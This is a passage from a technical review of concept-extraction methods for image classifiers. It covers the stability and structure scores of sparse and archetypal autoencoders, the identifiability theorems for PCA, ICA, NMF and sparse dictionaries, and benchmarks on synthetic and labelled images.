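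A count of good matches is more informative than the average alone. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of concepts whose best match has a cosine above 0.7. That share would be 50% in the first case above and zero in the second. The paper also reports a stricter count, in which both the concept vectors and the directions the encoder uses to detect the concepts must match.

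### Scores for the structure of a dictionary

Dead codes are concepts whose coefficient is zero on every patch. A high share means the dictionary is effectively smaller than its nominal size. The archetypal method's share of 0.02 is about 40 concepts out of 2,000. The score does not detect concepts that are active almost everywhere. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built autoencoders into image classifiers and found both dead concepts and concepts active on more than 60% of the activations. They suspect that some of the frequently active ones represent the average activation, which their autoencoders had no constant term to absorb.

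Coherence is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two concept vectors in the same dictionary. A value near 1 means that at least two concepts are near-duplicates, and a low value rules duplicates out. The archetypal dictionary scores worse than TopK (0.97 against 0.73), but a single pair can produce that score, so it doesn't indicate how many near-duplicates there are.

Stable rank and effective rank both estimate how many independent directions a dictionary really uses. They start from its singular values σⱼ:

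stable rank = Σⱼ σⱼ² / σ₁²,

effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ), with pⱼ = σⱼ / Σₗ σₗ.

Both scores would equal 1 if all the concept vectors were identical, and 768 if the vectors spread evenly over 768 dimensions. Fel and colleagues count lower scores as better because low values may indicate that the concepts share an organisation, such as a hierarchy. But a dictionary of 2,000 copies of one vector would also get the best possible score.

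The archetypal dictionary has a much lower stable rank than TopK's (5.9 against 141.6) but only a modestly lower effective rank (310 against 372). This is probably because it has one dominant direction, which lowers the stable rank far more than the effective rank. For vectors of length 1, the average squared cosine with the strongest direction is 1 divided by the stable rank. This gives a typical cosine of about 0.41 for the archetypal concepts and 0.08 for TopK's. If the archetypal concepts all point the same way along that direction, two otherwise unrelated ones have a cosine of about 0.17, which also raises the stability score.

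Negative interference measures how much concepts that are active together cancel each other out. It multiplies how strongly two concepts occur together by the dot product of their vectors, and keeps only the negative results. A high score means that the autoencoder often adds a concept and then partly subtracts it with another. If the concept vectors share a common direction, their dot products become more positive, which would lower this score too. The score also grows with the number of patches and the size of the coefficients, so the ratio between 135.7 and 0.012 can't be interpreted directly.

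Connectivity is harder to interpret because the paper's description and formula conflict. The text describes it as the diversity of concept pairs that are active together, with higher values allowing richer combinations. The formula is 1 minus the share of possible pairs that are ever active together, so a higher value would mean fewer combinations. The published numbers fit the formula. If 90% sparsity means 200 active concepts per patch, a single patch already contains 1% of all possible pairs, so TopK's score of 0.002 cannot be the share that occurs together. By the formula, 99.8% of TopK's pairs occur together at least once, compared with 84% for the archetypal autoencoder. The archetypal concepts would then combine in somewhat fewer ways, although the text's description implies more.

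### Plausibility as alignment with the class weights

Fel and colleagues also propose a "plausibility" score, which has nothing to do with how convincing an explanation is to people. For each class, it finds the concept vector closest to the class's weight vector wᵢ in the final layer. It then averages the cosines over all C classes:

(1/C) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, vⱼ).

A value of 1 means that every class's weight vector appears in the dictionary, and 0 means that no concept aligns with any class's weights.

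On ResNet50, the TopK autoencoder scored 0.23 with 512 concepts and 0.31 with 32,000. The strict archetypal version scored 0.59 and 0.61, and the relaxed version with δ = 1 scored 0.62 at both sizes. The archetypal versions' advantage was less consistent on ConvNeXt, another image classifier. The same relaxed version scored 0.12 with 512 concepts, below TopK's 0.17, but rose to 0.56 with 32,000, while TopK did not improve.

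These differences are too large to be due to chance, since the best of 32,000 random directions would reach only about 0.09 on ResNet50. But the ResNet50 score was almost as high with 512 concepts as with 32,000. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so with 512 concepts many classes must share their closest concept. Much of the alignment may therefore come from shared directions. Cluster centres may also align well with class weights before any autoencoder training, because a classifier's last layers group images by class. Scoring the cluster centres alone would show how much the training adds.

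It is also unclear how high the score should be. A dictionary made of the 1,000 class weight vectors would score 1, but it would explain a "shovel" prediction with a concept called "shovel". Useful concepts such as dirt may contribute to several classes without closely matching any of their weight vectors.

### Where the stability comes from

The same team designed the archetypal autoencoder, the plausibility score and several of the structure scores, so an independent check matters. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, repeated part of the stability experiment and attribute the result to the starting point. In the published code, every run starts its concept vectors at the same cluster centres, so two runs begin with identical dictionaries, while ordinary autoencoders begin with different random ones. High agreement after training may only show that the concepts did not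 move far.

To separate the two explanations, they started an ordinary TopK autoencoder from the same cluster centres, without the hull constraint. They used DINOv2 activations from rabbit photographs, following the example code released with the original paper. They report distances, which the table below converts to similarities.

| Autoencoder on DINOv2 | Stability (similarity) | R² |
|---|---|---|
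| Ordinary, random start | 0.57 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.542 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.93 | 0.570 |

The shared start alone made the ordinary autoencoder more stable than the archetypal one, and its reconstruction was also better. So the archetypal constraint was not necessary for high stability, and in this setting it reduced stability.

A stronger test is whether archetypal runs converge from different starting points. Brzozowski and Chung tried this only on a small language model, measuring distance by each concept's nearest neighbour instead of one-to-one matching. Archetypal dictionaries with random starts began about 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart, while ordinary ones reached about 0.17, so the constraint allowed some convergence but slowed it.

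They also note that the cosine can make unrelated cluster centres look similar. If activations have a large average value, all centres lie in roughly the same direction from the origin. For DINOv2, pairs of centres had an average cosine of 0.298, which fell to about zero after subtracting the average activation. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised the data, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The low stable rank in the 2025 table fits a shared offset like this, but a few genuinely dominant directions could also produce it.

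The critique has limits. Its vision test covers one class and one set of training choices, and lacks an archetypal run with a random start. Brzozowski and Chung have also proposed a competing remedy in *Aligned Training* (2026). But their main objection follows directly from the published code, and it is enough to undermine 0.93 as evidence that independent runs find the same concepts.

The theory in the original paper doesn't rescue that claim either. For two data sets A and A′ that differ by at most ε, Fel and colleagues prove that strict archetypal dictionaries satisfy

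‖V − V′‖ ≤ √k ε + 2√k min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖).

When the data are identical, ε is zero but the second term remains, and it is at least as large as the greatest possible distance between any two dictionaries inside the hull. The theorem therefore holds for any weights and does not show whether training twice would produce the same weights.

A fixed starting point is still useful because an auditor who reruns the method will get nearly the same dictionary. However, this repeatability is not evidence that the concepts come from the classifier.

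### Repeatability in other settings

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared autoencoders with the same layer and dictionary size but different sparsity (8, 16 or 32 concepts kept per position). On DenseNet-121, an image classifier, they report stabilities of 0.76 at a middle layer and 0.70 at the last block. They describe these results as on par with the 0.5 for TopK in the archetypal study. However, that study varied the seed rather than the sparsity, and it used DINOv2 and smaller dictionaries. The figures suggest that many concepts survive a change of sparsity, but they cannot show that autoencoders are more repeatable on DenseNet than on DINOv2.

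More recent work examines the encoder, which computes all the coefficients in a single step, as a possible cause of the instability. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead solve a small optimisation problem for each activation, as older dictionary methods do. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for the dictionaries and 35.9% higher for the coefficients than the average for six autoencoder methods. Agreement between coefficients matters because the explanation of a particular image depends on them, and comparing concept vectors ignores them. The method is slower than autoencoders, which were attractive partly for their speed.

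Repeatability also needs a control, since a method might return the same concepts from a network that has learned nothing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) ran this test on GPT-2, a language model. Autoencoders trained on the real model shared many concepts across seeds, but the shared fraction fell sharply when the model's weights were random. This is encouraging for stability as a measure, at least when the runs have different initializations. An archetypal autoencoder with a shared initialization could plausibly score well even on an image classifier with random weights, and the same control would reveal this.

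Concepts that reappear when training is repeated from independent starts can still be poor units of explanation. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) show that autoencoders on vision models often split one object among several concepts, so that the map of a "grass" concept has holes where other concepts are active instead. They attribute this partly to the training objective, which treats every patch separately and would not change if the patches of an image were shuffled. Encouraging neighbouring patches to use the same concepts produced more coherent maps on DINOv2 but made reconstruction somewhat worse, so R² would fall. The other scores in the 2025 table would not directly reflect the improvement either, because they also ignore where in the image a concept is active.

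## Under what conditions can the true concepts be recovered at all?

A dictionary can score well on reconstruction, completeness and stability while mixing the true concepts together. Ruling this out requires an identifiability theorem, which shows that under stated conditions a method's solution matches the true concepts up to order and scale. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) proves such theorems for concept extraction.

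Their setup assumes that K components z = (z₁, …, zK) lie behind every image. For photographs of birds, these might include wing colour and beak length. An unknown process g turns the components into an image, and the network turns the image into activations a. The components must appear linearly in the activations:

a = Dz,

where D is an invertible K × K matrix. Column i of D is the direction in which a moves when zᵢ changes, so the columns are the true concept vectors. An extraction method returns a matrix M, each row of which reads one concept's score from the activations. The method succeeds if

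Ma = PSz for every z,

where the permutation P reorders the components and the diagonal matrix S rescales them. (Leemann and colleagues write e for a, so their conditions are e = Dz and Me = PSz.)

### Two concepts and a rotation

Suppose that wing brightness z₁ and beak length z₂ are the only components, and that a = (z₁, z₂). The true concept vectors are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a bird with activations (3, 1) has coefficients 3 and 1. Now take a second dictionary at 45 degrees to the first, with vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Coefficients of 2√2 and √2 rebuild the same bird exactly:

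2√2 · (1, 1)/√2 + √2 · (1, −1)/√2 = (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1).

The same is true of every other bird, so both dictionaries have a relative ℓ2 error of zero. But they give different explanations. If the logit is z₁, the wings contribute all 3 points under the true dictionary. Under the rotated one, the first concept contributes 2 points and the second contributes 1. If the beak is lengthened until z = (3, 3), the logit stays at 3, but the rotated contributions change to 3 and 0. The rotated explanation therefore depends on the beak, even though the beak doesn't affect the logit.

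Recovering the true concepts requires a further assumption that rules out the rotated dictionary. Leemann and colleagues cite earlier proofs that unsupervised recovery is impossible without one. Assuming that the components are statistically independent is not enough by itself. Squires and Ravikumar explain that many different sets of independent components fit the same data if the mixing can be any invertible function.

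### What PCA and ICA can identify

The PCA theorem requires uncorrelated components with non-zero, unequal variances, and an orthonormal D, meaning that the network encodes the components at right angles and without stretching them. Any orthonormal M that makes the scores Ma uncorrelated then recovers the components, up to order and sign. In the bird example, the covariance of the two rotated coefficients is

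(Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2.

With variances of 4 and 1, the covariance between the rotated components is 1.5, so PCA rules out the rotated dictionary. With equal variances the covariance is zero, and PCA cannot distinguish the rotated dictionary from the true one. Leemann and colleagues consider orthogonal encoding unlikely in practice, even where the components are uncorrelated.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, a stronger property than being uncorrelated. Its theorem allows any invertible D, but requires the true components to be independent and at most one of them to have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Under those conditions, any M that produces independent scores recovers the components up to order and scale.

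To see how independence helps, let z₁ and z₂ be independent fair coin flips with values −1 and 1. The rotated coefficients (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are uncorrelated, but whenever one is non-zero the other is zero, and this dependence reveals the mixing. If z₁ and z₂ are instead independent Gaussians with equal variances, the rotated coefficients are also independent Gaussians, so the mixing can't be detected. Unequal variances don't help, because scaling a component and inversely scaling the matching column of D leaves the activations unchanged.

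Neither theorem covers concepts that tend to occur together, as they often do in photographs. Leemann and colleagues describe a ResNet50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and a strongly active concept turned out to respond to very dark images. An explanation is useful here only if it separates darkness from the lantern, but the two are correlated in the training images.

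### Using the way images form

Leemann and colleagues propose two criteria that restrict the process g, which turns components into pixels, but not the distribution of z.

Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that, in any one image, a small change in each component alters a separate set of pixels. For example, changing a bird's wing colour alters the wing pixels, and changing its beak length alters those around the beak. These sets can differ between images. Formally, each row of the Jacobian J_g has at most one non-zero entry. J_g has one row per pixel and one column per component, and each entry gives the rate at which that component changes that pixel.

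The network must also be a "faithful encoder", meaning that it encodes the components linearly and its activations respond only to pixel changes that a change in the components could produce. This second condition links the network's gradients to g. If J_h holds the gradient of each activation with respect to each pixel, then each row of D⁻¹J_h is a rescaled column of J_g, so the gradient map of a true concept marks exactly the pixels that the concept controls.

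So the true concepts have gradient maps that do not overlap. If one row of M mixes wing and beak, its map covers both regions. Because M must be invertible, at least one other row must also include the wing or the beak, so the two maps overlap. Therefore, if all the rows of MJ_h are disjoint, even at a single image, M can differ from the true solution only in order and scale. In practice, the method adjusts M by gradient descent to minimise the average overlap between the concepts' maps.

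Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) covers more kinds of image because it lets the maps share pixels, as long as they are orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products add up to zero. Orthogonality is weaker than disjointness and does not always exclude mixtures. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky split into a left and a right component. If both halves always affect their pixels equally strongly, then "brightness of the whole sky" and "difference between the halves" also have orthogonal maps. IMA therefore needs two images between which the components' effects change in strength by different factors. If the left half has twice the effect of the right in the second image, the maps of the two mixtures are no longer orthogonal there, and only the true components have orthogonal maps in both images.

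These assumptions replace independence but may be just as hard to satisfy. Darkness, as in the jack-o'-lantern example, can change almost every pixel and so overlap with every other concept. Leemann and colleagues accept that most practical images do not strictly meet either criterion. Faithful encoding is also doubtful, because image classifiers are known to react to tiny perturbations that change nothing a person would call a component.

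### Measuring recovery

Where the components are known, an alignment score can measure how well a method recovered them. Leemann and colleagues use DCI, named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and report its disentanglement part. A predictor learns to infer each true component from the discovered scores. Let Pᵢₖ be the share of concept i's usefulness that goes to predicting component k. The concept's score is

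1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ log_K Pᵢₖ,

which is 1 if the concept helps to predict only one component and 0 if it helps equally with all K. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) instead pairs each discovered concept with one component and averages the correlations within pairs. A third common score, R², measures how well a linear combination of all the concepts predicts each component.

On the rotated birds, with independent components of equal variance, DCI with a linear predictor is 0, MCC is 0.71 and R² is a perfect 1. Any invertible mixing leaves R² unchanged, so it can test whether the concepts are linearly encoded, but not whether each one has been recovered.

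In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) used artificial encoders to show where the other two scores, DCI and MCC, are misleading. DCI can indicate perfect disentanglement even when nine of ten components are missing from the concept scores. MCC rises when the true components are correlated, even if the concepts remain mixed. For example, if z₁ and z₂ have equal variance, the mixtures 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ have an MCC of 0.89 when z₁ and z₂ are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. MCC is also above zero for random concept scores, and it increases as the number of concepts grows relative to the number of samples. Leemann and colleagues avoided the distortion from correlation by training on correlated images and computing the scores on uncorrelated ones.

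### How much did the new criteria gain?

On two small synthetic datasets with exact gradients, the results matched the theorems. DMA recovered every component of images in which four bars each controlled separate pixels, while IMA failed because the strengths of the effects never varied. Only IMA succeeded on images of a single bar with changing colour, width and position, where the effects overlapped.

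The main experiments used Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with six components, such as floor colour, background colour and object size. Leemann and colleagues scaled each component from 0 to 1 and correlated two at a time by drawing the difference between them from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A smaller s means a stronger correlation, and they used s = 0.4, which they call a moderate correlation. They trained four types of variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from those numbers. All four had training penalties meant to give each component its own number.

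With three pairs of correlated components, this made twelve settings. DMA beat the autoencoder's own axes, PCA and ICA in eleven of them. Its largest gain over the autoencoder's own axes was 29%, for a BetaVAE with correlated floor and background colours, where DCI rose from 0.497 to 0.641. ICA reached 0.574 in that setting, so DMA's lead over the best older alternative was 12%. Across the twelve settings, DMA's median gain over the autoencoder's own axes was 8%, and in the one setting it lost, its score was 22% lower. These scores are averages over six components, which understates the effect on the two that were correlated. For those two alone, DMA raised the BetaVAE's score from 0.58 to 0.87.

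The gains were less reliable on photographs of a robot arm. DMA or IMA came first in only seven of twelve settings, and all the scores were below 0.4. Leemann and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoders, whose blurred reconstructions of the arm suggest that they had not encoded its position well.

Their test closest to ordinary image classification used a small network trained to sort Shapes3D scenes into eight classes. Four binary components determined the class, and the network had six activations. The table gives DCI scores.

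| Directions | s = 0.1 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.2 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own axes | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.286 |
| PCA | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.343 |
| ICA | 0.409 | 0.309 | 0.311 | 0.652 |
| IMA | 0.295 | 0.302 | 0.333 | 0.266 |
| DMA | 0.435 | 0.411 | 0.392 | 0.369 |

Without correlation, ICA did far better than the other methods, as its theorem suggests, because a classifier's activations form clusters and are far from Gaussian. With correlation, DMA scored highest, but it beat the best alternative by no more than 0.035. No method scored close to 1 with correlation, even though the scenes were designed and the number of components was known.

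To test the methods on real photographs, Leemann and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on CUB, a set of 11,788 images of 200 bird species with 312 annotated attributes, and extracted 30 concepts from a layer of 512 activations. The first DMA concept ranged from white birds to black birds. The components that generated these photographs are unknown, so they matched each concept to the attribute that ranked the species most similarly. The average rank correlation was 0.559 for DMA, 0.545 for the completeness-based method of Yeh and colleagues, 0.535 for IMA and 0.527 for ACE. PCA reached 0.440 and ICA 0.390, which they describe as not much better than random directions. Much of every score therefore comes from choosing the best of 312 attributes. DMA's lead over the method of Yeh and colleagues is also about the size of the variation between DMA's five runs, so the experiment does not show which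 of the leading methods is best.

### Do trained classifiers encode concepts linearly?

All four theorems assume a = Dz. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that classifier training can produce such an encoding. They assume that the probabilities of the class labels depend on the components through

p(y | z) = softmax(W*z),

where softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. Let n′ be the rank of W*, the number of independent combinations of components that affect the label. If the last hidden layer has at least n′ activations, every network with the lowest possible loss satisfies

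a = Az + ν(z),

where Az is linear and has rank n′, and ν(z) is a remainder that the final layer ignores. With fewer activations than n′, the best encoding is in general nonlinear. In a test with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders achieved a lower loss than linear ones when they had two, four or six activations, and both kinds were almost perfect with eight or more. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion for components that cluster around a centre for each class.

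This result supports linear encoding only up to a limit. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so with 1,000 classes n′ is at most 999. ResNet50's 2,048 activations are enough for the theorem to apply, but the theorem guarantees at most 999 linear combinations of the concepts, however many concepts the photographs contain. The rest of the activation space may encode other concepts in any form. The result also assumes that the network has reached the best possible loss on unlimited data.

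With a few more conditions, extraction would be unnecessary because each neuron would already encode exactly one component. Zhou and Klindt prove this for the case where activations are non-negative, training favours small activations, and there are exactly as many neurons as components. Their proof assumes a model in which the class generates the components. ResNet50's penultimate activations are non-negative, but most of its neurons respond to mixtures, so at least one of the other conditions must fail.

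Leemann and colleagues' theorems also require as many components as activations, which is a problem because nobody knows how many concepts a set of photographs contains. If there are more concepts than activations, D has no inverse and no M can satisfy Ma = PSz. The theorems also do not strictly cover cases with fewer concepts than activations, such as 30 concepts in 512 dimensions.

Class labels can supply information that the images alone lack. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) shows that if classes differ enough in the concepts they contain, the hidden concepts are identifiable without assumptions about their distribution. Methods such as ACE and CRAFT, which extract concepts from one class at a time, do not use these differences.

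### When NMF has only one solution

NMF can identify correlated concepts, given suitable images. The oldest sufficient condition is separability, known in satellite imaging as the pure-pixel assumption (*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, 2025). It requires that each concept appear alone in at least one image.

Without pure images, NMF can return mixtures of the true concepts. For example, every photograph of a dog might also show grass, with the ratio of the two coefficients always between 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. NMF could then return "three parts dog, one part grass" and "one part dog, three parts grass" as its concept vectors. Both vectors are non-negative, and non-negative amounts of them rebuild every photograph exactly.

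A weaker condition calls for coefficients that are "sufficiently scattered". With r concepts, the non-negative combinations of the images' coefficient lists must include every non-negative list x for which

x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) ‖x‖,

along with a technical condition that usually holds as well. For two concepts, the inequality is true of every non-negative list, so pure images remain necessary. For three or more, images with several concepts can be enough, provided that each concept is completely absent from some of them. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) states the resulting theorem: if both U and V are sufficiently scattered and UVᵀ equals A exactly, with as many concepts as the rank of A, the factorisation is unique up to order and scale.

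CRAFT's crops probably help, because a small crop is more likely than a whole photograph to show only one concept. But *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) argues that most datasets do not satisfy separability for both factors, and studies when a method can still identify some of the concepts. The need for exact factorisation is another obstacle, because NMF left large reconstruction errors in the 2023 comparison.

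### When sparse dictionaries have only one solution

Sparsity makes it possible to recover concepts even when they outnumber the activations. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its concept vectors that are linearly dependent. Suppose two coefficient lists, each with at most s non-zero entries, reconstruct the same activations. Their difference has at most 2s non-zero entries and reconstructs zero. If the spark is greater than 2s, that difference must itself be zero, so the two lists are identical.

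That makes the coefficients unique for a known dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar show that the dictionary is also identifiable, up to order and scale, if the spark is greater than 2s and every combination of s concepts can occur with any coefficients. The second requirement matters in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

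Zhou and Klindt connect this result to trained classifiers. If the components are sparse, and the combinations of them that determine the label have a large enough spark, the linear part of the activations has the same spark. In principle, dictionary learning can then recover the individual components even when they outnumber the activations.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark of a real dictionary is generally infeasible because the problem is NP-hard. An easily computed lower bound is 1 + 1/μ, where μ is the dictionary's coherence. The TopK autoencoder's dictionary on DINOv2 has a coherence of 0.73, so its spark is at least 3. This guarantees unique recovery only when each patch has one active concept, and the dictionary probably used about 200 per patch. The true spark may be much higher than the bound.

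*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) replaces the spark with a condition that is easier to check. For combinations of concepts that occur in the data, the size of the reconstructed activations must stay close to the size of the coefficients. The paper proves that the coefficients are then nearly unique, provided that concepts occur in varied enough combinations. It also proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee this, because for some dictionaries a second encoder can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different concepts on the same images.

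Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between runs, because the true concepts are unavailable for comparison. They treat this agreement as a prerequisite for recovering the true concepts. The available guarantees of recovery require strong conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has a single active feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) removes the need to know the number of features in advance, but it identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data, which may not be the set a classifier uses.

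## How do extraction methods perform on images whose concepts are known?

Because real classifiers rarely meet the conditions of the identifiability theorems, researchers also test extraction methods on images whose contents they know. They either draw the images and record which objects they put where, or use images that already have labels. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024), for example, uses computer-drawn objects labelled by shape and colour, and bird photographs labelled by colour and size, with three possible values for each attribute. Researchers run the extraction method on the activations without the labels, then score the discovered concepts against the known ones.

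### Fifteen shapes, five of which matter

Yeh and colleagues built an early test of this kind for their completeness-based method. Each of 15 shapes, such as a cross, has an independent 50% chance of appearing in an image, in a random colour and position. The network learns 15 yes-or-no labels that depend only on which of the first five shapes are present. For example, one label is whether shape 3 is present, and another is whether exactly one of shapes 4 and 5 is present.

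Each extraction method returned five concept vectors. To score them, let z_v be 1 if an image contains shape v and 0 otherwise, and let aₜ be the activations at position t. The match between a concept vector c and shape v is the accuracy of a simple detector:

Match(c, v) = P([maxₜ c·aₜ > e] = z_v),

where e is a fixed threshold and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. The alignment score takes the best concept for each of the five relevant shapes and averages the five accuracies.

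Yeh and colleagues also showed 20 graduate students the ten image patches closest to each concept vector and asked which shape the patches had in common. Eight students judged each method.

| Method | Relevant shapes identified (of 5) | Alignment | Alignment above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| k-means | 3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| ACE (on patches) | 3.0 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

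The last column corrects accuracy for chance, which the paper does not do. Each shape appears in half of the images, so a detector that always answers "absent" is right half the time. Subtracting 0.5 from the accuracy and dividing by 0.5 gives that detector a score of 0 and a perfect detector a score of 1. On this scale, ACE is about halfway between chance and perfect detection.

The older methods made three kinds of mistake. They returned the same shape twice, mixed shapes (one PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten patches), or returned one of the ten irrelevant shapes. But returning an irrelevant shape is a mistake only if the aim is to explain the predictions. PCA and k-means use only the activations, and a network may well encode shapes that don't affect its predictions. The winning method trains its concepts to preserve the predictions, so it also had information about which shapes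 were relevant.

### Location and importance: the two ECLAD scores

A concept can be active in the same images as a shape without responding to the shape itself. *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022) therefore also compares the locations of the concept and the shape. Its extraction method, also called ECLAD, collects the activations of several layers at each pixel and uses k-means to group the pixels by these activations. Each cluster is a concept, and its pixels form the concept's mask.

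They tested it on simple drawn images. In the AB dataset, images of class A contain the letter A, images of class B contain the letter B, and every image contains a plus sign that carries no information about the class. The researchers recorded a mask for each planted element, which they call a primitive. To compare a primitive p with a concept c, they add up how far each pixel of one mask lies from the other mask:

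d(p, c) = Σ over pixels of p of the distance to the nearest pixel of c,

DST(p, c) = average over images of d(p, c) + d(c, p).

Each concept goes with its closest primitive, p_c. The concept counts as aligned if that primitive is meant to determine the class and the distance is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise it is unaligned. With Cₐ for the set of aligned concepts, representation correctness is

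RC = −(1/|Cₐ|) Σ DST(p_c, c), summed over c in Cₐ.

A perfect score is zero. Importance correctness uses the importance I_c that the extraction method gives to each concept:

IC = (mean |I_c| of aligned concepts − mean |I_c| of unaligned concepts) / (largest |I_c|).

A perfect score is 1, which requires every aligned concept to have the maximum importance and every unaligned one to have none.

Because d sums distances instead of averaging them, a large letter gets a worse RC than a small one for the same error at the edges. This makes RC values hard to compare across datasets. RC also covers only the aligned concepts that a method found, so it doesn't penalize a method that finds the letter B but misses A entirely.

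Posada-Moreno and colleagues compared ECLAD with ACE and ConceptSHAP on six synthetic and two industrial datasets, using five network architectures and 20 random seeds. ECLAD's representation correctness was comparable to ACE's and better than ConceptSHAP's, and its importance correctness was the highest for most combinations of dataset and network. ECLAD had an advantage in locating concepts because the other two methods do not produce pixel masks. The researchers had to make masks for them, by testing image segments one by one for ACE and by enlarging a coarse grid for ConceptSHAP.

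Their worked example, a ResNet-34 trained on AB, is more informative than the averages. ECLAD found separate concepts for A, B and the plus sign. ACE found B and the plus sign but not A. ConceptSHAP found B twice and neither of the others. Posada-Moreno and colleagues count the missing A as a weakness of ConceptSHAP, but they note that B alone is enough to preserve the network's performance, which is the method's goal. B is enough because an image without one must belong to class A.

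The same case is a problem for the importance score. Suppose the network really does look only for B. A method that found all three concepts and correctly gave them importances of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the plus sign would have an IC of 0.5, because A counts as aligned. A method that found only B and the plus sign, with the same importances, would score a perfect 1, even though both methods describe the network correctly and the first does so more completely.

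### Collages and the score for always answering "absent"

In their 2025 study of archetypal autoencoders, Fel and colleagues introduced a test of what they call soft identifiability. It is less demanding than the theorems, since a concept has to detect an object but need not recover it up to scale. They made twelve datasets of collages, with four objects per image drawn from a set of 9 to 20. For each object, the score is the accuracy of the best detector that uses one concept and one threshold:

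maxᵢ,λ P([uᵢ > λ] = y),

where uᵢ is the coefficient of concept i, λ is the threshold and y records whether the object is present.

The results on ResNet activations run from 0.76 for k-means to 0.96 for the archetypal autoencoder. But if all n objects appear equally often, each is present in only 4/n of the images, so the answer "absent" is right with a frequency of

1 − 4/n.

Marking every object absent scores 0.56 with 9 objects, 0.67 with 12 and 0.80 with 20. A threshold above every coefficient gives this answer, and the score always uses the best threshold, so even a dictionary whose concepts never activate would reach these values. If the twelve datasets include one for each number of objects from 9 to 20, the lowest possible score averages 0.71.

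| Method on ResNet | Accuracy | Share of the distance from 0.71 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| ICA | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The order is the same, but k-means now looks only slightly better than no concepts, and the archetypal autoencoder's lead over the others grows. Scores near 0.8 are especially hard to interpret without the floor. A detector with no false alarms and an accuracy of 0.82 detects about 60% of an object's appearances when there are 9 objects in the set, but only 10% when there are 20. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on images with and without the object, would avoid this problem, because giving the same answer for every image scores 0.5 regardless of the number of objects.

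The score of 0.96 shows that the ResNet's activations contain the information needed to detect nearly all of the objects, so the weaker scores come from failures of extraction rather than gaps in the network's representation. K-means is at a clear disadvantage if it must assign a whole collage to a single cluster. The 0.14 difference in accuracy between the two autoencoders is harder to explain. Brzozowski and Chung's control, an ordinary TopK autoencoder started from the same cluster centres, would show how much of it comes from the archetypal constraint.

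### Rediscovering the classes of ADE20K

Photographs are a harder test than collages. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have marked the pixels of each object class, such as "person" or "toilet". They fitted dictionaries to the ImageNet activations of DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, without using labels. Then they checked whether any concept corresponded to an ADE20K class. They used the labels of ADE20K's training images to choose the best layer and autoencoder settings, and reported results on separate validation images.

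Their coverage score is the share of classes for which at least one concept reaches an average precision of 0.3. Average precision is calculated from a ranking of all image patches by the concept's coefficient, from highest to lowest. For each patch of the class, it takes the share of patches up to that point in the ranking that belong to the class, and then averages these shares. The result is 1 if all the patches of the class come first. Purity is less demanding, since it considers only the 16 patches with the highest coefficients and measures how many of them belong to the class.

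| Method on DINOv3 | Active concepts per patch | Reconstruction error | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.508 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.288 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 0.298 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 379 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Nested sparse autoencoder | 6.5 | 0.591 | 0.808 | 0.405 |

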